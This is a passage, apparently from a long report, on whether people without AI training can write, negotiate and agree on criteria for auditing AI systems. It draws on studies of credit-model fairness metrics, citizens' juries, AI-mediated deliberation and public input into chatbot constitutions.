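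Experts and affected people are also likely to miss different things. Experts are better able to notice that a company has chosen a flattering metric, but they may share the company's assumptions about what the system is for. Unlike the professional reviewers, the families in the 2019 study questioned the purpose of the Allegheny tool, but few families could have checked its error rates.

A company that captures a negotiation can also claim the consent of the people it affects. A refused applicant can dismiss a biased committee as a group of strangers, but she will find it harder to answer the claim that people like her agreed to the rules. Participants can limit this risk if they are free to publish a dissent. Oakland's commissioners voted in public, so the council couldn't claim that they had approved the cameras.

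Participants rarely changed the stronger party's main decision when that party controlled the process and could proceed without them. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the critics' strongest claim. The critics usually advise waiting until power is more equal, but this has a serious drawback because companies will go on choosing criteria in the meantime. Oakland's residents were never as powerful as the police, but they still gained a public review, annual figures and a lawful way to say no.

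Pandey and Saxena recommend building such rights into law and procurement contracts. They want agencies to publish demands for non-deployment along with other dissenting testimony, and governments to pay for independent community review. In the lender's case, an auditor could choose the participants and give them the approval figures, and a regulator could forbid the lender to use the system until the auditor had published the participants' objections in full. The participants would need paid staff to examine the figures. Hiring those staff itself would give the lender another way to capture the negotiation, so the money would have to come from a regulator or an industry levy.

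## Can people without AI training write testable criteria?

Paid staff and a guaranteed hearing won't help refused applicants much if they can't tell the auditor what to test. If they can only say "treat people like me fairly", an expert has to choose the metric and the threshold, and so regains much of the control that negotiation should share.

### Forty-seven criteria for a credit model

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people with no training or work experience in AI to write fairness criteria for a model that labels people as good or bad credit risks. The researchers had trained the model on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 people with 20 facts about each, such as their savings, their credit history and whether they have a telephone. The model was right 76% of the time. It is a logistic regression,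 a simple model that gives every input a weight, so participants could see how much each input counted.

Each participant spent about 95 minutes with the researchers, who first explained the data, the model and the idea of legally protected features such as gender. Participants then described fairness in their own words. Next they saw cards explaining eight existing metrics, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and the outcome test. Finally they created criteria in an on-screen tool, where they could choose whom to protect, pick a metric, combine several or build a new formula from menus. If the tool couldn't handle an idea, the participant explained or sketched it, and a researcher turned it into code on the spot. Participants could then see whether the model met their criteria.

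They produced 47 criteria, between one and five each:

| Type of criterion | Criteria | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers and everyone else |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 | Two tests for gender, both of which the model must pass |
| A new outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Equal error rates for foreign and other workers with short loans |
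| A rule on how the model uses its inputs | 18 | 12 | No use of gender, foreign-worker status or telephone |

Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, 13 concerned features the law doesn't protect. One participant applied the equal opportunity metric to unskilled workers. An auditor who checks only legally protected groups would not run that test. Several participants dealt with gender and age through rules on inputs instead.

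Thirteen participants tried to imagine the biases other people might face, while five drew on their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who had once been rejected for being one. One participant protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset typically protect only the younger group.

### Two of the criteria as formulas

One participant took an existing metric, predictive equality, and narrowed it. Let D = 1 mean that the model predicts good credit and Y = 0 that the person is in fact a bad risk. L is the length of the loan in months, and F records whether the person is a foreign worker. The criterion is

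P(D = 1 | Y = 0, L ≤ 24, F = yes) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, L ≤ 24, F = no)

The formula requires that, among bad risks with loans of up to two years, the model misclassify foreign workers as good risks at the same rate as other people. Luo and colleagues describe the limit as one year, but their formula uses 24 months. The two versions could produce different verdicts in a real audit, so whoever proposed the criterion would need to check the final formula as well as the description.

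Another participant required the model to pass two tests for gender:

(people whose prediction stays the same when their recorded gender is switched) ÷ (all people) = 1

P(D = 1 | female) = P(D = 1 | male)

In the first test, the auditor switches each person's recorded gender, changes nothing else and checks that everyone's result stays the same. The second test is demographic parity. All eight criteria that combined metrics joined them with "and", although the tool also offered "or", weights and an order of priority. The participants who wrote these criteria wanted strict tests, and may not have realised how often fairness metrics conflict.

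Three participants arrived at a metric that was missing from the cards, the false negative rate, which is the share of good risks that a model labels bad. The hypothetical lender refused 100 of its 500 creditworthy applicants, so its false negative rate is 20%. An overall rate can't reveal differences between groups, but it measures the error that creditworthy applicants have most reason to fear.

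### Thresholds, and who did the work

All 18 participants also set thresholds, mostly allowing a deviation of 0% to 20% from a perfect result. One wanted zero deviation while admitting "that's probably not likely in practice". With 500 applicants in each group, a lender would fail a zero threshold for demographic parity by approving just one more applicant from one group than from the other. Two participants rejected a single cut-off and set several levels, such as fair, partially fair and unfair.

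The researchers still partly determined what these thresholds meant. There is no standard way to score rules about inputs, so they used the percentage of a participant's rules that the model obeyed. If someone writes ten rules and accepts up to 20% being broken, the model can break the rule on gender and still pass, because it has broken only 10% of them. With only four rules, breaking that one would fail the model, because it would be 25% of them.

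Some groups that participants defined were so narrow that the dataset had nobody in them. The researchers filled these groups with artificial applicants generated from patterns in the real data. This let participants see a result immediately, but an auditor couldn't use invented applicants as evidence of how a lender treats real ones.

The dataset also records whether each person was a good or bad risk, and many of the criteria rely on this. A real lender has no such record for the people it refuses, so an auditor could not fully check some criteria even if participants wrote them clearly. This affects the rule about unskilled workers, the rule about foreign workers and the false negative rate, but not the two gender tests.

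Participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts afterwards. They rated the overall workload at 7 out of 21, though mental demand averaged 11.9 and one person gave it 20. Eleven of the 18 had master's degrees and six listed computing, IT or hardware as their field, so they were not typical borrowers. The study is good evidence that educated people can write testable criteria with a researcher beside them. It doesn't show how they would manage without one, or whether a group could agree on a metric, since everyone worked separately.

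### Leaving an input out

The largest group of criteria governed how the model uses its inputs. More than half of these (ten criteria from nine participants) only required the developer to leave out certain inputs. Luo and colleagues compare this to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it doesn't explicitly use protected features. They also note that one feature can indirectly encode another. For example, foreign-worker status might reflect race.

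Suppose the hypothetical lender deletes each applicant's group from its data and trains a new model. The new model approves 60% of applicants from the north of the city and 40% from the south, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B live in the south, the approval rates are

Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Group B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

These are the same rates the lender had before, so the ratio between the groups is still 0.79 even though the model satisfies the rule. Participants could also ban the applicant's district, but occupation or housing may carry much of the same information, and each ban may remove something that helps predict repayment. Some participants proposed keeping an input but setting its weight to zero, which has the same weakness. The hospital algorithm never used race, so it would have satisfied a rule against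 using it.

The participant who wrote two tests for gender had, in effect, found the remedy. If the lender's auditor applied the same two tests to groups A and B, the new model would pass the first, because switching an applicant's group would change nobody's result. It would fail the second by 12 percentage points. Eight participants wrote criteria for both inputs and outcomes. Four wrote only rules about inputs, so they had no way to notice a remaining disparity.

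A ban can also make the disparity harder to find. One participant asked why a lender needs to collect gender at all, then wondered whether there might be "statistical reasons". One is that an auditor who doesn't know applicants' gender can't compare men's and women's approval rates. It would be better to give auditors this information but keep it out of the model.

Exclusion rules still have a purpose. Someone may object to a lender judging them by their gender, whatever the effect on approval rates, and leaving gender out answers that objection, at least for direct use. The auditor should then report that the lender doesn't use gender, without implying that men and women get equal results. To check the rule, auditors need the model's list of inputs, which outside auditors often can't access.

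Participants may also have focused on inputs because they saw the 20 inputs and their weights, and heard which features the law protects, before anyone asked them what fairness meant. People who read refusal letters first might have written different criteria.

### Patients, parents and teachers

Other participants have found measurement harder. PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) is a £3.5 million British project that builds audit tools for people without AI expertise. In its workshops, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents considered two systems. NHS Scotland uses the first, SPARRA, to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged five to nine to help specialists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

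According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), participants easily identified potential problems, including some that the developers didn't seem to have considered. They found it daunting to decide how to measure these problems, but step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier metrics helped. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) adds that participants named impacts missing from existing lists of AI harms. They also wanted to record benefits. They felt constrained by having to choose between a pass and a fail, and suggested a third option for impacts that fit neither.

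In this co-design exercise, participants used the two systems as examples to work out what an audit should involve. The exercise shows that lay people can think of criteria for a system in use, but it does not show whether SPARRA met them.

PHAWM has since released a free audit tool, or workbench. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes the four stages of an audit. The organisation that starts the audit describes the system in plain language, then invites users and affected people to take part. Each participant identifies good and bad impacts, creates metrics for them and gives the system a pass or fail. The organisation then collects the results and decides what to do.

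The workbench gives participants more say over metrics than most audits do. But it produces a separate verdict from each person and leaves the organisation to reconcile them. If the organisation also owns the system, it could steer the audit in its own favour by choosing whom to invite and how to describe the system.

### Searching for a famous doctor

Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, examined the limits of what participants notice. They held three workshops of two and a half hours with 21 people, mostly students and university staff. Participants tried a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. One version matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to reorder the results by meaning.

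Before using the system, participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came first, followed by freedom from bias, accuracy and control over the ranking. Nobody turned these criteria into metrics or set thresholds for them. The researchers had just shown everyone a search for "chemist" whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity, which may have prompted some of the concern about bias.

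Participants then searched for "famous doctor". On a standard measure of how high relevant results appear, where 1 is perfect, the keyword version scored 0.09 and the neural version scored 1. Participants also preferred the neural version, but they noticed that the doctors it listed were mostly men and mostly European, which a relevance score doesn't measure. However, an expert could have found the same problem by choosing an existing fairness metric for rankings.

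In the last task, the researchers tampered with the results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. They showed participants only those five results, to make the biography easier to spot. Participants accepted the list at first, and became suspicious only after facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

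Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust that participants had developed in the neural version during the earlier tasks. They had no comparison group of experts, or of people who hadn't seen it do well, so the cause remains uncertain. Still, participants overlooked an obviously irrelevant result even though relevance was their most common criterion. They would probably have caught it if they had been made to grade each result in turn.

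*Beyond Bias Detection* found a similar gap between holding a value and acting on it. Its 110 participants judged 13 government decision systems described in scenarios. They applied their ideas of fairness consistently and adjusted them to the context, but recognising a bias didn't always lead them to treat it as a design priority.

### Hawaiian history

Schools in Hawai'i are a clearer case of participants bringing knowledge that auditors lack. The state requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers are rapidly adopting generative AI. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook's relationship with the islands. The answer mentioned Cook's welcome, the growing tension and his death, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought.

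The researchers held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, who discussed misrepresentations they had encountered and designed tools for finding them. The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western narratives or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problematic answers. Because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, they wanted to trace the genealogy of a piece of knowledge, meaning how it had been passed down, and ordinary software for attributing sources would not have satisfied them.

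An outside expert might have checked the Cook answer for false statements and found none. The teachers' criterion concerns what the answer omits and whose account it follows. An auditor could make this criterion testable by asking a chatbot 50 history questions and having several Hawaiian teachers record whether each answer included a Native Hawaiian account. The metric would be the share of answers that did, and it would depend on the teachers' judgement.

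The educators proposed tools but did not carry out an audit. Zhao and colleagues warn that the particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

### Letting users define success

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave a browser extension to 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States and asked them to use ChatGPT normally for two weeks. When a conversation seemed worth reflecting on, students submitted a link to it, stated its purpose, described how it had gone and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

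The students sent 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194. The average rating was 4.19, but 45 conversations (23%) had failed according to the student's rating or comments. In one, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that the answers were inaccurate "about 10% of the time". Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement could therefore count some failures as successes.

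In this study, users set the standard for each task by saying what they wanted and whether they got it. Ojewale and colleagues designed the form and sorted the failures into categories such as misinterpretation and factual error, but they acknowledge that a community evaluation should let the community help decide what to measure. They didn't set a failure rate at which ChatGPT would fail the evaluation overall.

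Students chose which conversations to report, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails them. It also leaves out errors they didn't notice, since a student who was satisfied with a false answer would have recorded the conversation as a success. The researchers found only seven conversations whose main failure was a factual error, and they regard that as a minimum.

### Who supplied what

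The studies differ in whether participants supplied the criterion, metric and threshold, and whether anyone tested a system in use.

| Study | System | Criterion | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Model trained for the study | Participants | Participants, with researchers' help | Participants |
| PHAWM workshops | One system in use and one prototype, as examples | Participants | Participants, with prompts and examples | Participants wanted more than pass or fail |
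| Rezk and colleagues | Search engine built for the study | Participants | None set by participants | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Generative AI that teachers use, discussed but not audited | Participants | Ideas for tools | None |
| Ojewale and colleagues | ChatGPT in everyday use | Participants, for each task | Researchers | None |

Only the credit study took participants through all three steps and then ran the tests, but its model did not assess real applicants. In the only full test of a deployed system, researchers chose the metric and there was no pass mark. The studies in the table are also less independent than they appear. The same grant supported PHAWM, the search workshops and part of the credit study, and PHAWM's leader, Simone Stumpf, co-wrote the credit study.

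None of these studies gave the same system to experts and lay people and compared what they found. *Queering the Audits* (2026), which reports on a workshop where 16 people audited AI systems for harms to queer communities, acknowledges this gap. Its participants had technical AI backgrounds, so the workshop does not show whether lay people would have found comparable harms.

### From 20 inputs to open-ended behaviour

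The 18 rules about inputs are the hardest to transfer from a credit model to a chatbot, and as written they would be of little use. A chatbot receives free text, so a developer has no gender field to remove, and the chatbot may infer a user's gender from a name or a passing remark. It also has no single weight for gender that a developer could set to zero. Luo and colleagues suggest software that estimates how much each input contributes to a complex model's output, but such estimates are less certain than reading a weight.

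Criteria for outcomes transfer better. Rezk and colleagues describe an earlier audit that changed only the names on identical CVs to check whether a ranking system favoured some ethnic groups or genders. This resembles the credit participant's test of switching gender. Participants auditing a chatbot could choose which names, dialects or occupations to vary and which requests to test. They would also have to define a good answer, because a chatbot doesn't sort people into good and bad risks.

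In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025) separate predictive from generative systems at the first step of PHAWM's audit method. They argue that the two need different strategies and criteria because a risk score may be biased, while a text generator may also produce misinformation or offensive material. Their method was at an early stage, and they had not yet tested it across different fields.

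Coverage is a bigger problem than wording. A lender's auditor can take every application from the past six months, but nobody can list every request that a chatbot might receive. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that no fixed pool of auditors can cover the possible inputs, and that participants also have the burden of inventing harmful content to test. Reports from real use, like the students', spare them that work but miss whatever users don't notice or report. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, which would give a more reliable failure rate.

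None of these groups tested an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as sending messages or changing files. Lay people could easily write some criteria for agents. Writing "It must never submit a form in my name without asking me" requires no knowledge of statistics, and an auditor can check the rule against a log of the agent's actions. Showing that an agent will always follow the rule is much harder, because even a long run of successful tests can miss a rare breach. Participants can say which actions are unacceptable and describe situations that might lead an agent to take them. Technical staff would still have to turn those descriptions into thousands of repeatable tests, and participants would need to check that the tests still measured what they had asked for.

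## Do groups agree on criteria, and what do they agree on?

The people who wrote fairness criteria for the credit model each worked alone, so none of them had to compromise. An audit that issues one verdict needs one set of criteria. If 18 people bring 18 standards, someone has to combine them, and the method may affect the verdict as much as the standards do.

### Private standards for a credit model

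The EARN (explain, ask, review and negotiate) Fairness study tested this in 2025. Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people with no background in AI as "decision subjects", meaning people an AI system might be used to make decisions about. Each spent an hour with a researcher and a program that explained eight fairness metrics using the German credit data. They then ranked their three favourite metrics and set thresholds.

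Six of the metrics compare groups. The most popular was conditional statistical parity, which seven participants put first:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Here L is a feature that a lender may reasonably consider, such as an applicant's job, savings or credit history. An auditor using this metric might compare approval rates for men and women with the same kind of job.

The other two metrics measure fairness to individuals. Counterfactual fairness tests whether switching someone's recorded gender changes the model's output, and here the test is extended to age group and foreign-worker status. Consistency measures how similarly the model treats each applicant and the five applicants who most resemble them. Six people ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first, including two who ranked them equal. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although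 it is the metric AI researchers use most.

The thresholds varied even more. The maximum gap participants would accept between two groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, with a median of 9. Participants also set limits for subgroups, such as women under 25, and for the individual metrics. Only two of the 18 participants chose the same three limits, and those two preferred different metrics.

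The hypothetical lender's approval rates differ by 12 points, so four of the 18 people would pass its system and 14 would fail it. The four-fifths rule would allow this lender a gap of 11.2 points, and the same 14 people were stricter than that. But all 18 would have passed the lender on equal opportunity, where its gap is zero, so in this case agreeing on the metric matters more than agreeing on the threshold.

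### Three teams and three routes to a deal

Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences. One person missed the session, so 17 negotiated. Each team had an hour to find a metric or combination of metrics that every member approved. The researchers kept a voting method in reserve but didn't need it.

Team 1 mostly used majority votes. It chose subgroups over single groups, dropped the three least popular metrics and narrowed the rest to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, then split three against three. One member objected that a lender using a group metric could refuse him a loan but approve someone with identical finances from a favoured group. Another replied that choosing counterfactual fairness, the individual metric, would be selfish. They agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to check counterfactual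 fairness when somebody complains.

In Team 2, each member defended their top three metrics and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed combining a group metric with an individual one. Five of the six wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric, and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

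Two members dominated Team 3's debate. The member who favoured counterfactual fairness persuaded the team to apply it first. Conditional statistical parity came second, provided that it covered at least age and gender.

All three teams therefore combined a subgroup metric with an individual one. The researchers had not asked them to agree on a threshold, and members' private limits for subgroups show that they had not settled on one. The last column of the table assumes each team found a 12-point gap between subgroups and put it to a majority vote.

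| Team | Agreed metrics, in order | Members' private limits on subgroup gaps (points) | Hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness | 2, 5, 10, 20, 20, 25 | Tie, 3–3 |
| 2 | Conditional statistical parity, then counterfactual fairness and consistency | 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 | Fail, 5–1 |
| 3 | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity | 0, 10, 20, 20, 32 | Pass, 3–2 |

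Three teams with almost the same metrics could therefore have reached three different verdicts on the same system. Discussing thresholds might have brought members closer to agreement, but Team 2's experience with metrics suggests that they might equally have held firm to their own positions.

### Did they agree or avoid choosing?

The teams reduced eight metrics to two or three, and discussion affected which ones they kept. If participants' first, second and third choices score three, two and one points, conditional statistical parity comes first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Yet two of the three teams dropped consistency. In Team 1, one member pointed out that it would be hard to explain to people which "neighbours" the model was comparing them with.

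Combining metrics also let each side keep the metric it preferred, but this works only if a system can satisfy both. Luo and colleagues note that group and individual fairness need not conflict in principle, but that optimising for particular metrics can make them conflict.

For example, the model the lender trained without applicants' groups scores 100% on counterfactual fairness, but it favours the north, where most of group A live. If the same pattern holds among applicants with the same job, the 12-point gap remains, and the model fails conditional statistical parity for anyone whose limit is below 12 points.

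The lender could fix this by dropping the applicant's district from the model. The model would then satisfy both metrics, as long as nothing else in the data served as a proxy for group membership, but it might predict repayment less accurately. Alternatively, the lender could keep the district and approve southerners from group B more readily than southerners from group A. That would close the gap, but changing a southerner's recorded group could then change the result, which was the Team 1 member's objection to group metrics.

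The order of the two tests matters when the second is only a fallback, but not when a system must pass both. Under Team 1's agreement, the lender that made the second repair would pass until a southerner from group A complained. Under Team 3's agreement, it would fail the first test if the team insisted on a perfect score. Luo and colleagues report no rule for cases where the two tests give different results, so an auditor would have to choose between them, as the teams had been trying to do.

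### Nobody at the table had money to lend

Every participant was a decision subject, and no bank, regulator or operator took part. The study therefore shows that people in roughly the same position can agree, an easier task than the negotiation Guba and Lincoln had in mind. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred group metrics and lending experts mainly preferred individual ones.

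None of the metrics the three teams agreed on accounts for whether people repay, a gap that a lender would probably have noticed. A system that approved everyone would get a perfect score on all three teams' metrics, because it would treat every subgroup alike, ignore changes to recorded gender and give similar people the same answer, but it might bankrupt the lender. A system that refused everyone would also get a perfect score, and it would be no use to the lender or to applicants.

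The teams had seen metrics that involve repayment, including equal opportunity and the outcome test, and left them out. If a lender had been present, they might have kept one of these metrics, or the talks might have failed. Luo and colleagues say future work should include other kinds of stakeholders.

### The same question to two juries

Repeating the process with different people is a better test of whether an agreement is stable. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, did this with two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate on a policy question. In February 2019, 18 people met in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry, for five days each, with the same facilitators, materials and presentations. The organisers chose jurors to match England's population on age, gender, ethnicity,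 education and employment, and paid them £500.

The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. System B matched a human expert and could give a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The jurors discussed these systems in four settings and then voted anonymously. Across both juries, the votes were:

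| Setting | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors strongly agreed on accuracy in the two health cases. Many reasoned that an accurate diagnosis saves lives and that patients seldom ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis. In the hiring and justice cases, they saw more value in explanations, which could expose biased data or help people improve their prospects. No system won a majority in the justice case.

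The two juries gave similar results in three of the four settings. In the hiring case, Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B. The Coventry jury alone would have suggested a clear public preference. If the 36 votes were shuffled at random between the two juries, a difference this large in support for B would occur only about 2% of the time, although comparing four settings makes it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. The Coventry discussions may have moved people towards B, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

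The two juries may have agreed partly because they heard the same witnesses. In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have affected the comparison. A jury that heard different witnesses might not reach the same result.

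Other stakeholders may also disagree with the jurors. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though they weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it.

Unlike the EARN teams, the jurors didn't have to agree, so the results still show the minority of eight who chose system C in the justice case. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for people to receive an explanation, although only three voted for a system that offered one. Reporting only that jurors preferred system C there would have hidden this. The jury format preserves disagreement, but the auditor or policymaker still has to decide what to do about it. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest different rules for different fields, which fits the health results but leaves the rule for hiring unsettled.

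### Agreement through an AI mediator

A five-day jury is expensive, and researchers have tried using AI to find common ground faster. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024. Several of them describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it keeps the winner from each batch of 16 drafts and shows the group four winners. The members rank the four, criticise the winning statement and then rank revised versions. A round takes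 about 15 minutes, and the members never talk directly, so nobody can dominate as two people did in EARN's Team 3.

Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's version at more than 56%, which still leaves a large minority. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided afterwards. When they repeated the experiment with a representative UK sample, different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. This is some evidence that a second group would reach a similar position, at least on those topics.

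On average, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share. But an average can hide groups in which the minority had no influence. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues that a mediator should guarantee minorities some influence in every deliberation.

The prediction step is a particular risk for people with unusual views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined other algorithms that predict how individuals will judge a text, and found that they worked better for people with popular opinions. People who had supplied more examples of their judgments did not get significantly better predictions. If the Habermas Machine has the same weakness, it could discard a statement before anyone sees it, even though a dissenter would have supported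 it. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants inspect and correct the predictions.

They also propose scaling the method up by seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages. They haven't yet shown that this works. If one person at every table held the same objection, 100 people would share it, but it could disappear in the first round.

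Vagueness may be the bigger problem for audit criteria. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that seeks endorsement from large groups may produce short, bland statements, although they found the statements from their small groups informative. Nearly everyone would endorse "the system should treat applicants fairly", but that criterion has no metric or threshold. A mediator designed for auditing would have to reject such statements, even though they would probably win the most votes.

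*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason their way to disagreement. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) accept that an AI mediator can find more common ground than a human one, but consider it unsuitable for any binding process if nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. They compare it to an accurate vote count that nobody can audit. This objection has some force in AI evaluation, because an auditor who relied on such a mediator would be checking one opaque system against criteria produced by another.

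*Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take up so much of participants' time. Any agreement the representatives reached would be a prediction of what people would accept, so someone would have to ask those people whether they accept it.

### A thousand people write rules for a chatbot

AI companies have asked the public what rules their models should follow, and these rules also serve as criteria for judging the models' behaviour. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a written list of principles called a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the public's statements into an alternative constitution.

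The participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed about three-quarters of them as duplicates, irrelevant, offensive or otherwise unsuitable, leaving 275. Software then sorted participants by their votes and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. To stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. It multiplies the share of each group that agrees with a statement *s*:

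GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

A statement that everyone in the larger group supported and everyone in the smaller group opposed would score zero, even though about 65% of participants agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller would narrowly miss it, scoring 0.72 despite the support of about 86% of participants.

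That strongly protects a minority that the software detects, but does little for anyone else. If 30 people inside the larger group rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, its score would fall only from 1 to about 0.96, even if those 30 were the only participants with a particular disability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the process still involves a kind of majority rule.

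Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did this to keep the training comparable, and they say that no true reference point existed. But this meant that the length of the company's document determined how much consensus a public rule needed, rather than any judgment about how much agreement a rule ought to have.

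Opinion converged on most statements. The median score was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. But the final list makes the participants look more united than they were, because the method removed statements that divided them. *Collective Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic blog post on the project, describes two excluded statements, one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

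The disagreement remains when a chatbot has to answer a question on which liberty and welfare conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to make trade-offs between the principles. The EARN teams had likewise agreed on what to include without deciding what to prioritize.

Nobody repeated the exercise with a second sample, and Huang and colleagues expect that other publics would write different rules. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot participants had submitted off-topic statements. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's constitution.

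### OpenAI's survey and what came later

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

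The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules as an AI model interpreted them. It doesn't show how much participants agreed with one another, and they never met to negotiate. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which could have influenced how it interpreted the rules.

OpenAI considered only preferences that participants broadly shared, and left disagreements among them to future research. After an internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final wording with participants, which Guba and Lincoln's credibility test would require. A minority had less protection in this process than in Anthropic's, where one group's opposition could at least keep a rule out. OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can look for the disagreements it set aside.

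Both companies still ask the public for its views. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in mechanisms like collective alignment. Anthropic's rules now have named authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors", and thanks colleagues and external reviewers.

In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) reports a later and much larger public exercise, a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025. It found broad agreement across party lines, with 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanting the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. The sample was large enough that a second national survey at the time would probably have found much the same. But respondents chose from lists of hopes, fears and policies, and did not have to say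 how many errors a system may make or which group should bear them.

Respondents were clearer about who should not decide. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 43% trusted independent experts.

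## Does participation change what is deployed? The Amsterdam welfare pilot

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for rules and then decided how to use the answers themselves. Amsterdam did much the same with benefit recipients when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In March 2022 the recipients' representatives wrote to the city, telling it to stop. The city went ahead and tried the model on real applicants in 2023. It abandoned the model 20 months after the letter, but gave reasons other than the recipients' objections.

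### Choosing whom to investigate

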